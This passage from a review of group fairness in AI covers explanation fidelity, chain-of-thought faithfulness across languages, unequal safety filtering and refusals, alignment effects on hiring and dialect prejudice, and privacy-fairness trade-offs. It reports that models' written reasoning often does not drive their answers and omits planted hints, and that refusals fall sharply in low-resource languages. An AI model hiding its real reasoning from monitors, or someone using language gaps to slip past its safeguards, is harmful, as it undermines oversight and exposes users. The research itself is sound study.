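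The same kind of gap occurs in early language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six explanation methods on GPT-2 and four models based on BERT. Every method could produce significant differences between genders, even when the models' training data were free of gender bias. The study concludes that the explanation methods are mainly responsible. If so, this gap has a different cause from the one Farnadi and colleagues propose. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a review of six years of papers from one workshop, also notes that methods which improved fairness did not reliably improve explanations.

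Even equal fidelity would not guarantee equally useful explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) distinguishes equal fidelity from "epistemic fairness", the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them. For example, an accurate explanation in English is of little use to someone who reads only Bengali.

### Stated reasoning in different languages

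Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Users read this text as an explanation, and developers monitor it for signs of dangerous behaviour. The text is useful for these purposes only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. One common test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably reached the answer some other way. Researchers have applied such tests almost entirely in English.

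*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one experiment, another model tried to replace a single word of the written reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, this noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. The paper proposes that a model ignores its written reasoning when it can recall the answer and has to follow it otherwise. Consistent with this, dependence on the reasoning did not rise in the same way for mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language.

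The main weakness is that the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. Comparing only questions that a model had answered in both languages reduces this problem. On those that required knowledge, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For mathematics and logic, the figures were 73 and 40. Nobody knows how the models would have behaved on the questions they failed to answer properly. Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the range in the amount of text available, so the trend depends heavily on those two languages. Under the strictest checks, the difference between the two types of question kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant.

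If the result holds, it does not fit the cascade, because the explanations are more faithful in the languages with the least data. When one wrong word changes the answer, the stated reasoning is more faithful but the answer is also less robust, so by this test Yoruba speakers get more faithful explanations than English speakers but less stable answers.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in school mathematics. They changed a number in the last sentence of a model's reasoning and counted how often the model gave the false number as its answer. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 12% of cases in English, 43% in German and 60% in Swahili. The problems were originally in English and have long been public, so the model may have learned some of the English answers during training.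 Two Qwen3 models rarely repeated the false number in any language, and the researchers suspect these models were trained on the problems.

A model can follow its written reasoning faithfully even when that reasoning is poor. Zhao and colleagues gave a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 the reasoning it had written for Telugu questions, along with the same questions in Chinese, and its accuracy in Chinese fell to 40%. When they paired its Chinese reasoning with the Telugu questions, accuracy in Telugu rose to 87%. Even when an answer depends on the written steps, those steps may leave out other influences. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models, across many languages, almost never mentioned a misleading hint that researchers had planted in the question.

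Speakers of many languages may be unable to read a model's reasoning, because models tend to reason in English whatever the language of the question. When Zhao and colleagues asked the smaller DeepSeek model to reason in Bengali, only 2% of its reasoning was in Bengali, and it answered 56% of general-knowledge questions correctly. Starting its reasoning with a Bengali sentence raised the share of Bengali to 94% but lowered accuracy to 34%. A Bengali speaker using this model would have to choose between readable reasoning and a better chance of a correct answer. The same method raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Bengali from 51% to 62%, so not every model has this trade-off. But *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that reasoning in the user's language generally lagged behind reasoning in English, especially in mathematics. Most of the models in these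 studies were small, and all are now old. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning, so the differences between languages may not be the same in current systems.

### Whether memorized groups are harder to explain

Farnadi and colleagues give no evidence for their claim that memorization makes a model harder to explain, and none of the studies described here tested it. A direct test would measure how strongly a model has memorized each record, then check whether explanations have lower fidelity for the most memorized records within each group. It would also have to reduce memorization and measure whether fidelity improves.

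The argument is plausible for methods like LIME. If a model has memorized that one unusual applicant repaid a loan, it may approve her while rejecting all similar applicants. A simple rule that fits those applicants will then be wrong about her. But Balagopalan and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, measured the quality of explanations on records held out of training, so their studies could not have detected a problem that mainly affects memorized records.

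The language results suggest that recall can make stated reasoning a worse explanation, but for the opposite group. The models seem to have recalled the most answers in English, and their English reasoning had the least influence on what they answered. This kind of recall differs from memorizing one person's record, because the facts in a general-knowledge test probably appear many times in the training data.

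## Unequal safety protection

Developers add safeguards to foundation models to limit harmful content. They train models to refuse some requests, and they run separate filters over what users write and what models answer. A safety disparity is a difference between groups in how well these safeguards protect people or in how much they restrict them. It covers three kinds of failure:

- missed harm, where a safeguard lets through more of the abuse aimed at one group
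- wrongful blocking, where a safeguard stops more of one group's own harmless speech or questions
- uneven safety training, where training improves a model's treatment of some groups more than others.

For a group *g*, the usual measures of missed harm and wrongful blocking are

miss rate(*g*) = harmful texts about *g* that pass ÷ all harmful texts about *g*

wrongful-block rate(*g*) = blocked harmless texts by or about *g* ÷ all harmless texts by or about *g*.

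To detect uneven training, researchers compare a model's treatment of each group before and after the training.

### How one filter fails the same group twice

Suppose a filter blocks every post that contains a word from a list of anti-gay insults, and the list includes "queer". The filter blocks "I'm a queer teacher and I love my job" but allows "People like that shouldn't be near children" because it contains no listed word. If the filter misses 60 of 100 hateful posts about gay people and blocks 30 of 100 harmless posts by gay people, its miss rate is 60% and its wrongful-block rate is 30%. A longer list would catch more of the hateful posts but probably block more of the harmless ones too.

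Commercial filters have both missed hate speech and flagged harmless content. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. All five often missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. The services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

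Each service gives a text a score, and some of these errors depend on the cut-off the customer chooses for blocking. On a partly machine-written set of implicit statements, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Its AUROC was 0.83, meaning it usually scored hateful texts above harmless ones, so a lower cut-off would have caught more hateful texts but also wrongly blocked more harmless ones. Google's service had an AUROC of only 0.65, so it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones less reliably, and changing the cut-off would not fix that.

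### Detecting abuse of different groups

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve English datasets into a benchmark of 46,781 texts. About 70% of the texts express bias, including hate, stereotypes and assumptions about which jobs suit which gender. A detector has to identify the target from nine categories, such as race, religion, disability and age. The study compares the categories with the highest and lowest miss rates, and compares texts aimed at both gender and race with texts aimed at only one of them.

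| Detector | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | Gap between categories (points) | Gap for gender and race together (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no examples in prompt | 44.0% | 18.4% | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 35.9% | 18.6% | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 27.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples | 7.5% | 55.2% | 19.9 | 9.7 |
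| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 32.5% | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 22.5% | 20.8 | 30.5 |

Llama Guard, a model built to moderate chatbots, missed fewer biased texts after it received examples, but its gap between categories grew by half. The small fine-tuned models had some of the narrowest gaps between single categories, but they did much worse on texts aimed at gender and race together, which a developer who checked one category at a time would not have noticed.

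These gaps partly reflect the kind of bias in each category. Llama Guard flagged almost none of the sentences in three datasets that link jobs to gender, a bias it was not built to detect. A miss can also mean that a detector flagged the bias but labelled the wrong target. This may explain some of the gap for Llama 3.1 70B, which left under 5% of biased texts unflagged. A wrong label matters when auditing a dataset, but a filter would still block the text. The benchmark also compares whole categories, so its figure for religion does not separate bias against Muslims from bias against Christians.

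### Refusals that favour marginalized groups

Models sometimes protect marginalized groups more than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hateful requests with a blank for the target, filled the blank with each of 41 groups, and sent the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Among the ten religious groups, all three models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often, and Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates. The models refused requests about Americans, Canadians, French people and heterosexuals less often. Gemini and Llama also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

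This is the reverse of what we would expect if marginalized groups simply received worse protection. Rarity does not explain the pattern either, because the religious group with the fewest refusals was Taoists, whom English text probably mentions far less than Christians or Jews. More plausibly, developers train models against the forms of hatred they know best. If so, a group that few developers think about can receive less protection whatever its size.

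A model can also refuse requests about different groups at nearly equal rates but write different content about them. In *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women. The requests were harmless, such as a profile of a job applicant or a story about a nurse. The model refused at most one request in 800 for any group. But words from a list of stereotyped terms, such as "submissive" and "aggressive", appeared in 10.4% of the texts about Muslim men, 8.0% of those about Christian men, 6.6% of those about Christian women and 5.3% of those about Muslim women.

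The highest and lowest rates differ by a modest 5.1 points, and the group that belongs to two marginalized categories had the lowest rate. The type of request mattered more than the group. The highest rate for any group was 23% in stories and 4% in personnel memos, so two auditors who each used only one of these types could have reached opposite verdicts. The list also includes "quiet" and "traditional", so a story set in a quiet office counts as stereotyped. Because all the requests were harmless, the low refusal rates are good evidence against wrongful blocking in this model, but they don't measure missed harm.

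### Safety across languages

Refusals vary much more between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found a similar fall, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the West African languages.

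A failure to refuse is not always harmful, because a model may misunderstand the request or answer with nonsense. Studies that judge the content of the answers find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, a rate of 9.3%. If the English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of no unsafe answers to 75 prompts would be below one in a thousand. The gap was smaller than one that earlier researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023. However, a small classifier judged the answers, and the note cites evidence that English-centred safety classifiers become much less accurate on text localized for African languages.

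*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger test, which Singapore's AI safety institute led with government institutes from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom. They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers judged each answer, accepting it only if it was both safe and relevant. Every language scored within about 10–15% of English. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese lagged behind English, as Kiswahili did, so a shortage of data is not the only plausible cause. In several languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

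The institutes call these findings indicative. Most results come from a single run with few annotators, and irrelevant or garbled answers can lower a language's score even when they are harmless. Still, the exercise suggests that the difference in actual harm is smaller than the large fall in refusals implies, at least for the languages and models it covered.

*MSTS* (2025) tested models by pairing pictures with questions about whether to do something dangerous. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in English or any of ten other languages. MiniCPM-2.6, a smaller open model, gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in English and 7.5% of the time in the other languages. A gap between languages is therefore not inevitable, although GPT-4o might still show one on harder questions.

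Aziz and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their three models. They found a direction in the embeddings that separates harmful from harmless requests in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but requests in low-resource languages scored lower along it. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In a low-resource language, they score about 4 and −2. The scores separate the two kinds equally well in both languages, but the model refuses almost no requests in the low-resource one.

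A complete loss of information about harm therefore cannot explain many of the failures, which is evidence against flattening as their cause. The title overstates the evidence, because a shift in scores is itself a difference in how a model represents the two languages. The finding also covers only one coarse distinction, which a model could make correctly while losing finer ones.

The shift suggests that adjusting the cut-off for each language could reduce the disparity, using a few examples and no retraining. Aziz and colleagues judge such repairs by selectivity, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. One earlier method, AdaSteer, missed fewer harmful requests but refused so many harmless ones that its selectivity was only 6.8 points.

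### Alignment and hiring decisions

Safety training can also change how a model treats people in tasks it would never refuse. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), 29 language models chose between job applicants in 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 applicants from public data on the skills, education and experience the job requires. Each applicant's CV had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled, and stated these traits explicitly in a block near the top.

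Each model made 70,800 choices between two CVs. Because the researchers knew every applicant's exact qualifications, they could estimate separately how much weight a model gave to qualifications and to each group label. Nine of the models were base models, and the other 20 were aligned, meaning their developers had trained them further on selected data to follow human norms and preferences.

| Comparison | Effect in base models | Effect in aligned models | Aligned models' choices between equals | Human employers' positive responses |
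|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | +0.026 | +0.119 | 53 to 47 | 4% more |
| Black against white applicants | +0.019 | +0.079 | 52 to 48 | 32% fewer |
| Disabled against non-disabled applicants | −0.035 | −0.066 | 48 to 52 | 41% fewer |

An effect of β multiplies an applicant's odds of selection by *e*^β. For women, *e*^0.119 is about 1.13, so aligned models would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100. All 20 aligned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black applicants. Some models favoured disabled applicants and others penalised them, but on average disability lowered an applicant's odds about as much as having six months less education. This penalty was larger in occupations where more disabled people work.

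The last column comes from an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The models penalize disability much less than the employers do, and their treatment of Black applicants is the opposite of the employers'. The comparison is rough because employers in such experiments often have to infer race from a name, whereas the models are given it in a statement.

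To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten aligned models with the base version of each. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models chose almost at random and gave little weight to anything. Alignment also increased the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%.

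The disability penalty shrank relative to the effect of qualifications after alignment. The study's coefficients imply that before alignment, a disability hurt an applicant's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, compared with 0.9 fewer years afterward. But alignment increased the absolute penalty, which decides the outcome between two equally qualified applicants. The relative penalty matters more when qualifications differ, so a better-qualified disabled applicant had a better chance after alignment than before.

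The study also found that alignment affected the three groups differently. Aligned models gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit for the same general skills, but penalized them more when a CV showed no work experience. For applicants with average qualifications, the extra credit was 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black applicants and 0.037 for disabled applicants, on the same scale as the table. The added penalties were small and similar, from 0.011 to 0.015.

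Wang, Shen and Thaler suspect that the alignment data are responsible, but they could examine these data only for the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish everything. Of 110,295 safety conversations, 4.6% mention disability, 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. The gap is wider in conversations about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appears 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. It is widest in conversations that advocate a group's equality, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

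The researchers then changed one label on a CV, for example from not disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the internal state of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 towards choosing that applicant. Averaged over all layers, alignment shifted this effect by +0.184 for race, +0.094 for gender and only +0.049 for disability. At the final layer, the shift for disability was negative (−0.083), while the other two were strongly positive.

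Comparing matched models gives good evidence that alignment causes the uneven treatment. The evidence linking this treatment to scarce data is weaker because it comes from only three groups in one family of models. The order of the groups also does not fully fit that explanation. Conversations about the treatment of a group concern race more often than gender, yet across the ten pairs alignment helped women more than Black applicants. Researchers could test the link directly by adding conversations about disability to the data, repeating the alignment and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

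### Dialect prejudice after safety training

Even if a model favors applicants whose CVs state that they are Black, it may not favor people whose race it infers from their language. Hofmann and colleagues studied this in 2024 by adapting the matched guise test from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the character of speakers of different dialects. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writers were like. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes the results, the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in the newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. This training seemed to have changed what the models said about race when it was named,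 without removing their negative associations with the dialect.

Those models are now old, and later tests complicate the result. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found unfavourable associations in all its models even when the prompt named African Americans. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, and found stronger bias when a model saw the two versions together. Software that ranks applicants against each other makes similar comparisons, so testing it on one text at a time could underestimate its bias.

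Preference training may contribute to the problem. It often relies on a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally scored replies in mainstream English above replies in African American Language, even when the user wrote in African American Language. That preference need not be harmful, since some users may dislike a chatbot that imitates their dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a more worrying finding, that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language. If a reward model misjudges which answers these speakers prefer, a chatbot trained with it will serve them less well.

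### Whose values define harm

Every figure for missed harm or wrongful blocking depends on someone's decision about what is harmful. Farnadi and colleagues point out that groups can disagree about this because their moral values differ, and that current models may reflect dominant Western values. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a multilingual set of test prompts that separates harms recognised everywhere, such as instructions for violence, from harms specific to one place, such as a local insult that looks innocent in translation.

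The case for local standards is that outsiders overlook such insults and may misread local manners. Vij and colleagues noticed that the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite. They also concluded that translating test prompts literally is not enough. A benchmark translated from English mainly tests whether models protect speakers of other languages from the harms that English speakers chose, so it may underestimate how much local abuse a model misses.

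*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the institutes' exercise as an "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore chose the models, built the tools and led the overall analysis. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but the records do not show that Kenya has a right to repeat the test.

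Common standards make results comparable. If each country defines harm differently, a higher miss rate in one language may reflect only a stricter definition. Common standards can also protect people from prejudice in their own communities. Where most people approve of hostility towards gay people, a standard that follows local opinion could classify that hostility as acceptable and a gay person's request for advice as harmful.

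In response to the argument for local control, Vladimirova and colleagues would let developers adapt a system to each setting but require them to disclose, in a common format, which groups, prompts and definitions they tested and how they counted refusals. Outsiders could then see where two standards differ, but this would not settle which one should apply, and a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look good. A shared minimum standard for threats to life and safety, with additions written by the people at risk in each place, would keep results partly comparable without letting outsiders or a local majority set every definition.

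## When a fix for one gap widens another

Two gaps can affect each other without sharing a cause. Protecting privacy, defending a model against attacks and equalizing its error rates all change how the model trains, and a change that helps on average can harm a small group more than everyone else. Shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run carries a similar risk. The best-studied example is differential privacy, which reduces the leaks of training data described earlier.

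### What differential privacy does to a training step

The limit that differential privacy places on each record's influence has an exact definition. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, *M* the training process, and *S* any set of models that training could produce. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, adding one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, but almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. Researchers typically choose an ε between 1 and 10.

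Neural networks usually meet this guarantee through a modified training step, which Cresswell writes as

θ_new = θ − λ [ (1/*B*) Σ clip(*g*ᵢ) + (σ*C*/*B*) ξ ], where clip(*g*) = *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, λ for the step size and *B* for the number of records in the batch. The gradient *g*ᵢ is the pull of record *i* on the weights, and it tends to be large when the model is badly wrong about that record. The step has four parts:

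1. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than the bound *C* to length *C*.
3. Average the results.
4. Add random noise (ξ) in proportion to *C*, so that the pull of a single record is hard to detect.

Suppose a batch has 95 majority records with gradients of size 0.5 and 5 minority records with gradients of size 4. The sizes add up to 47.5 for the majority and 20 for the minority, or about 30% of the total for the minority. Clipping each gradient to a maximum size of 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but reduces the minority's sum to 5, which is under 10% of the new total.

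Raising the bound to 4 would restore the minority's share, but it would also quadruple the noise. If σ is 0.8 and each group's gradients all point the same way, the minority's gradients sum to 5 against noise of 0.8 with the lower bound, and to 20 against noise of 3.2 with the higher one, a ratio of 6.25 in both cases. The majority's ratio drops from 59 to 15, so the higher bound narrows the gap between the groups without giving the model a clearer signal from the minority.

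### The first evidence of unequal costs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In their clearest experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500.

| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
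|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) gives a definition from earlier work that makes such costs comparable:

privacy cost for a group = accuracy without privacy − average accuracy with privacy.

Accuracy fell by 20 points on the digit 8 but by only 1 point on the digit 2, from 99% to 98%. Clipping and noise together lowered accuracy much more than either did alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the large gradients of the 8s can outweigh the noise unless clipping shortens them. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it only by weakening the privacy guarantee.

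The same pattern appeared in data about people. A model that classified gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images, than on lighter-skinned ones. Most of the darker-skinned images came from a different collection, which may also have contributed to the gap.

A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African American English, for which it had 1,000 training tweets, than on standard English, for which it had 60,000. But to speed up training, the researchers had added special emojis to 90% of the tweets, and these revealed both the answer and the dialect. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well the model learned a rare symbol, so its results are good evidence about the effect of rarity but weak evidence about dialect.

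### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model may avoid much of this harm because it starts private training with smaller errors. In the earlier example, if pretraining cuts the minority's gradients from 4 to 1, clipping at 1 removes nothing from them.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They took a network pretrained on 14 million everyday images and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8. By their calculation, this guarantee stops an attacker from reliably picking out whose record was in the training data, unless the attacker has already narrowed the choice to fewer than 18 people. The model's AUROC on the CheXpert dataset was 89.2%, compared with 90.0% for the same network without privacy.

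In a second X-ray dataset, patients were grouped by combinations of age, sex and race. On average, the difference between a subgroup's score and the overall score was about the same with and without privacy protection, whatever the subgroup's size. Results for the smallest subgroups varied more in both directions, so an average change near zero does not rule out a real loss for some of them.

Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had also pretrained their face model on everyday images. Berrada and colleagues' much larger batches and careful tuning of the noise probably helped too. However, their privacy guarantee covers only the records used in fine-tuning, so it does not protect someone whose photograph was in the pretraining data.

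*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) used 193,311 X-rays from a German hospital and a network pretrained on other chest X-rays. Differential privacy lowered the average AUROC from 89.7% to 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and to 83.1% at ε = 0.29, an unusually strict setting. The gap between women and men did not consistently widen or narrow as privacy became stricter. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with under 3% of the training images, but their accuracy advantage over other patients grew from 4.0 points without privacy to 7.1 at the strictest setting.

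The researchers think this is because young patients' X-rays are easier to read. Across diagnoses, too, the loss of accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06), but diagnoses that were already hard tended to lose more. This fits how clipping works, since it limits large gradients whether or not they come from rare records. A large group whose records are hard to classify may therefore lose much more accuracy than a small group whose records are easy.

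The same study also trained a model without pretraining on 1,625 scans for pancreatic cancer. At ε = 0.29, the model was 9.5 points less accurate for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for the other patients, compared with 0.3 points without privacy protection. At ε = 8, this disadvantage disappeared. These figures come from only three training runs and vary widely between them.

The newest results suggest that the kind of pretraining also matters. *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds: pretraining on labelled everyday images (ImageNet), on everyday images without labels (DINOv3), and on labelled chest X-rays. The table gives the gap in AUROC between age groups, in percentage points. Each range covers three levels of privacy.

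| Test data | No privacy | Private, from ImageNet | Private, from DINOv3 | Private, from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 1.6 | 6.0–12.2 | 6.0–7.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| PadChest | 3.3 | 7.0–7.4 | 8.2–9.4 | 3.8–4.6 |
| CheXpert | 5.1 | 6.6–7.3 | 4.3–5.6 | 6.6–6.9 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 5.3 | 4.3–4.8 | 6.5–7.7 | 4.0–5.9 |
| UKA-CXR | 4.0 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.5–3.7 |

The first row is the least reliable, although the researchers emphasize it. Only 69 of the 3,000 test images came from patients over 70, and three of those showed atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), one of the five labels in the average. The 12.2-point gap also occurred at the weakest privacy level, where noise should have done the least harm. PadChest has thousands of images in every age group and is better evidence that chest X-ray pretraining keeps the gap close to its original size. On UKA-CXR, the largest of the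 five datasets, privacy narrowed the gap slightly from every starting point.

Differences in overall accuracy may explain part of the disagreement between these studies, because a private model that loses almost no accuracy has little loss to spread unequally across groups. With ImageNet pretraining, the 2026 models lost more than 11 points of AUROC on CheXpert at their weakest level of privacy, while Berrada and colleagues' models lost less than one.

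A gap between groups can also shrink because the model fails both. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained private random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not use gradients. In one test on data from a bank's marketing campaign, accuracy was below 5% for both younger and older customers whose true outcome was the favourable one. Accuracy rose for everyone else, so the model was apparently predicting the unfavourable outcome for nearly everybody.

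### Training against attacks

At each step of adversarial training, the defence mentioned earlier, an algorithm looks within a fixed distance of a training example for the input the model gets most wrong, and the model then trains on that input. Cresswell cites several studies in which this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs and widened gaps between classes.

An invented example shows how making a model more robust can make it less accurate for a smaller group. On some scale, pictures of cats are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and pictures of dogs between 3 and 5, so a boundary at 2.5 classifies them all correctly. If the model must also stay correct when an attacker moves any picture by up to 2 points, no boundary works for both, because altered cats can reach 4 and altered dogs can reach 1. If 90% of the pictures are cats, the model makes the fewest errors under attack by moving the boundary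 to at least 4. It then classifies every cat correctly, even under attack, but mistakes at least half of the unaltered dogs for cats. Pictures of trucks at 20 are far enough away that they can still be classified correctly.

The model sacrifices the rarer class here, but the conflict arises because the two classes are so close. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the model would still make the fewest errors by sacrificing one of them. The studies that Cresswell cites attribute the wider gaps to similar features of the data, to some classes being harder than others, and to biased representations from pretraining. Only the last cause resembles the cascade argument. These classes are categories to predict rather than groups of people, so the same effect on a marginalized group is plausible but needs to be tested separately.

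Defending a model against such attacks can also make privacy worse. One study that Cresswell cites tested six defences, and all six made membership inference more successful.

### When equal error rates expose a group

Fairness constraints can have the opposite problem from differential privacy. They make the model give more weight to a small group, which may make it memorize that group's records. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested a constraint called equalized odds, which requires error rates to be equal across groups for people with the same true outcome.

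They generated 2,500 artificial records, split between two groups and two outcomes, and used half for training. The smallest of the four subgroups had about 25 training records. Ordinary neural networks classified 50.1% of those correctly, and the constraint raised this to 78.8%. But it also raised the accuracy of membership inference on the subgroup from 61.8% to 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. For the other three subgroups, membership inference accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The risk for one especially exposed record rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

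The constraint cut the largest gap in error rates from 37.3 points to 0.1 on the training data, but only from 43.0 to 27.5 on the test data. Memorization would produce this pattern, because memorizing the records of 25 people does little to reduce errors for other members of their group. *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?* (2024) shows mathematically that memorizing part of the data can equalize standard fairness measures while creating disparities within a group.

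A looser constraint gave a better balance. When Chang and Shokri allowed a gap of 10 points on the training data, the test gap fell to 33.2 points and overall test accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.8%. Reducing the allowed gap to almost zero narrowed the test gap by only another 6 points and lowered accuracy to 83.8%. The privacy risk to the subgroup grew as the models became fairer.

In 2022, *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* interpreted this and related work as strong evidence that individual privacy and group fairness are incompatible. It also cited a proof that some models cannot satisfy both differential privacy and a fairness constraint exactly. The proof does not rule out a model that nearly satisfies both, and later experiments are less discouraging.

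Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real datasets and on artificial data like Chang and Shokri's. The methods did not consistently increase the risk of membership inference. The type of method that Chang and Shokri had used reduced the risk in random forests but did poorly in neural networks and single decision trees. A simpler method, which gives more weight to under-represented records, reduced the risk slightly. Small subgroups remained the most exposed under every method.

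Their theory helps explain both results. If a group's records mostly affect the group's own part of the model, removing one record from a group of *n* changes the model's output for that record by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. One record out of 25 therefore has a hundred times the influence of one out of 2,500. In this simplified case, doubling the weight of every record in the group leaves the influence of each unchanged, because the opposing pull of the other records doubles too. If the group shares its part of the model with other groups, extra weight can increase that influence.

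The fairness methods kept overall accuracy within 1 to 3 points of the original, but they raised or lowered accuracy for individual subgroups by as much as 33 points. All the models were small and used tabular data, so the results may not apply to foundation models.

Fine-tuning a model for fairness can also protect one kind of private information. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) proposes it as a defence against attackers who want to learn what share of the training data a group made up. This protects a fact about the group, which is different from hiding whether a particular member's record was in the data.

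### Are such conflicts the rule?

Cresswell considers five goals: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability, and measuring a model's uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs, he finds published cases of each goal being pursued at the expense of the other.

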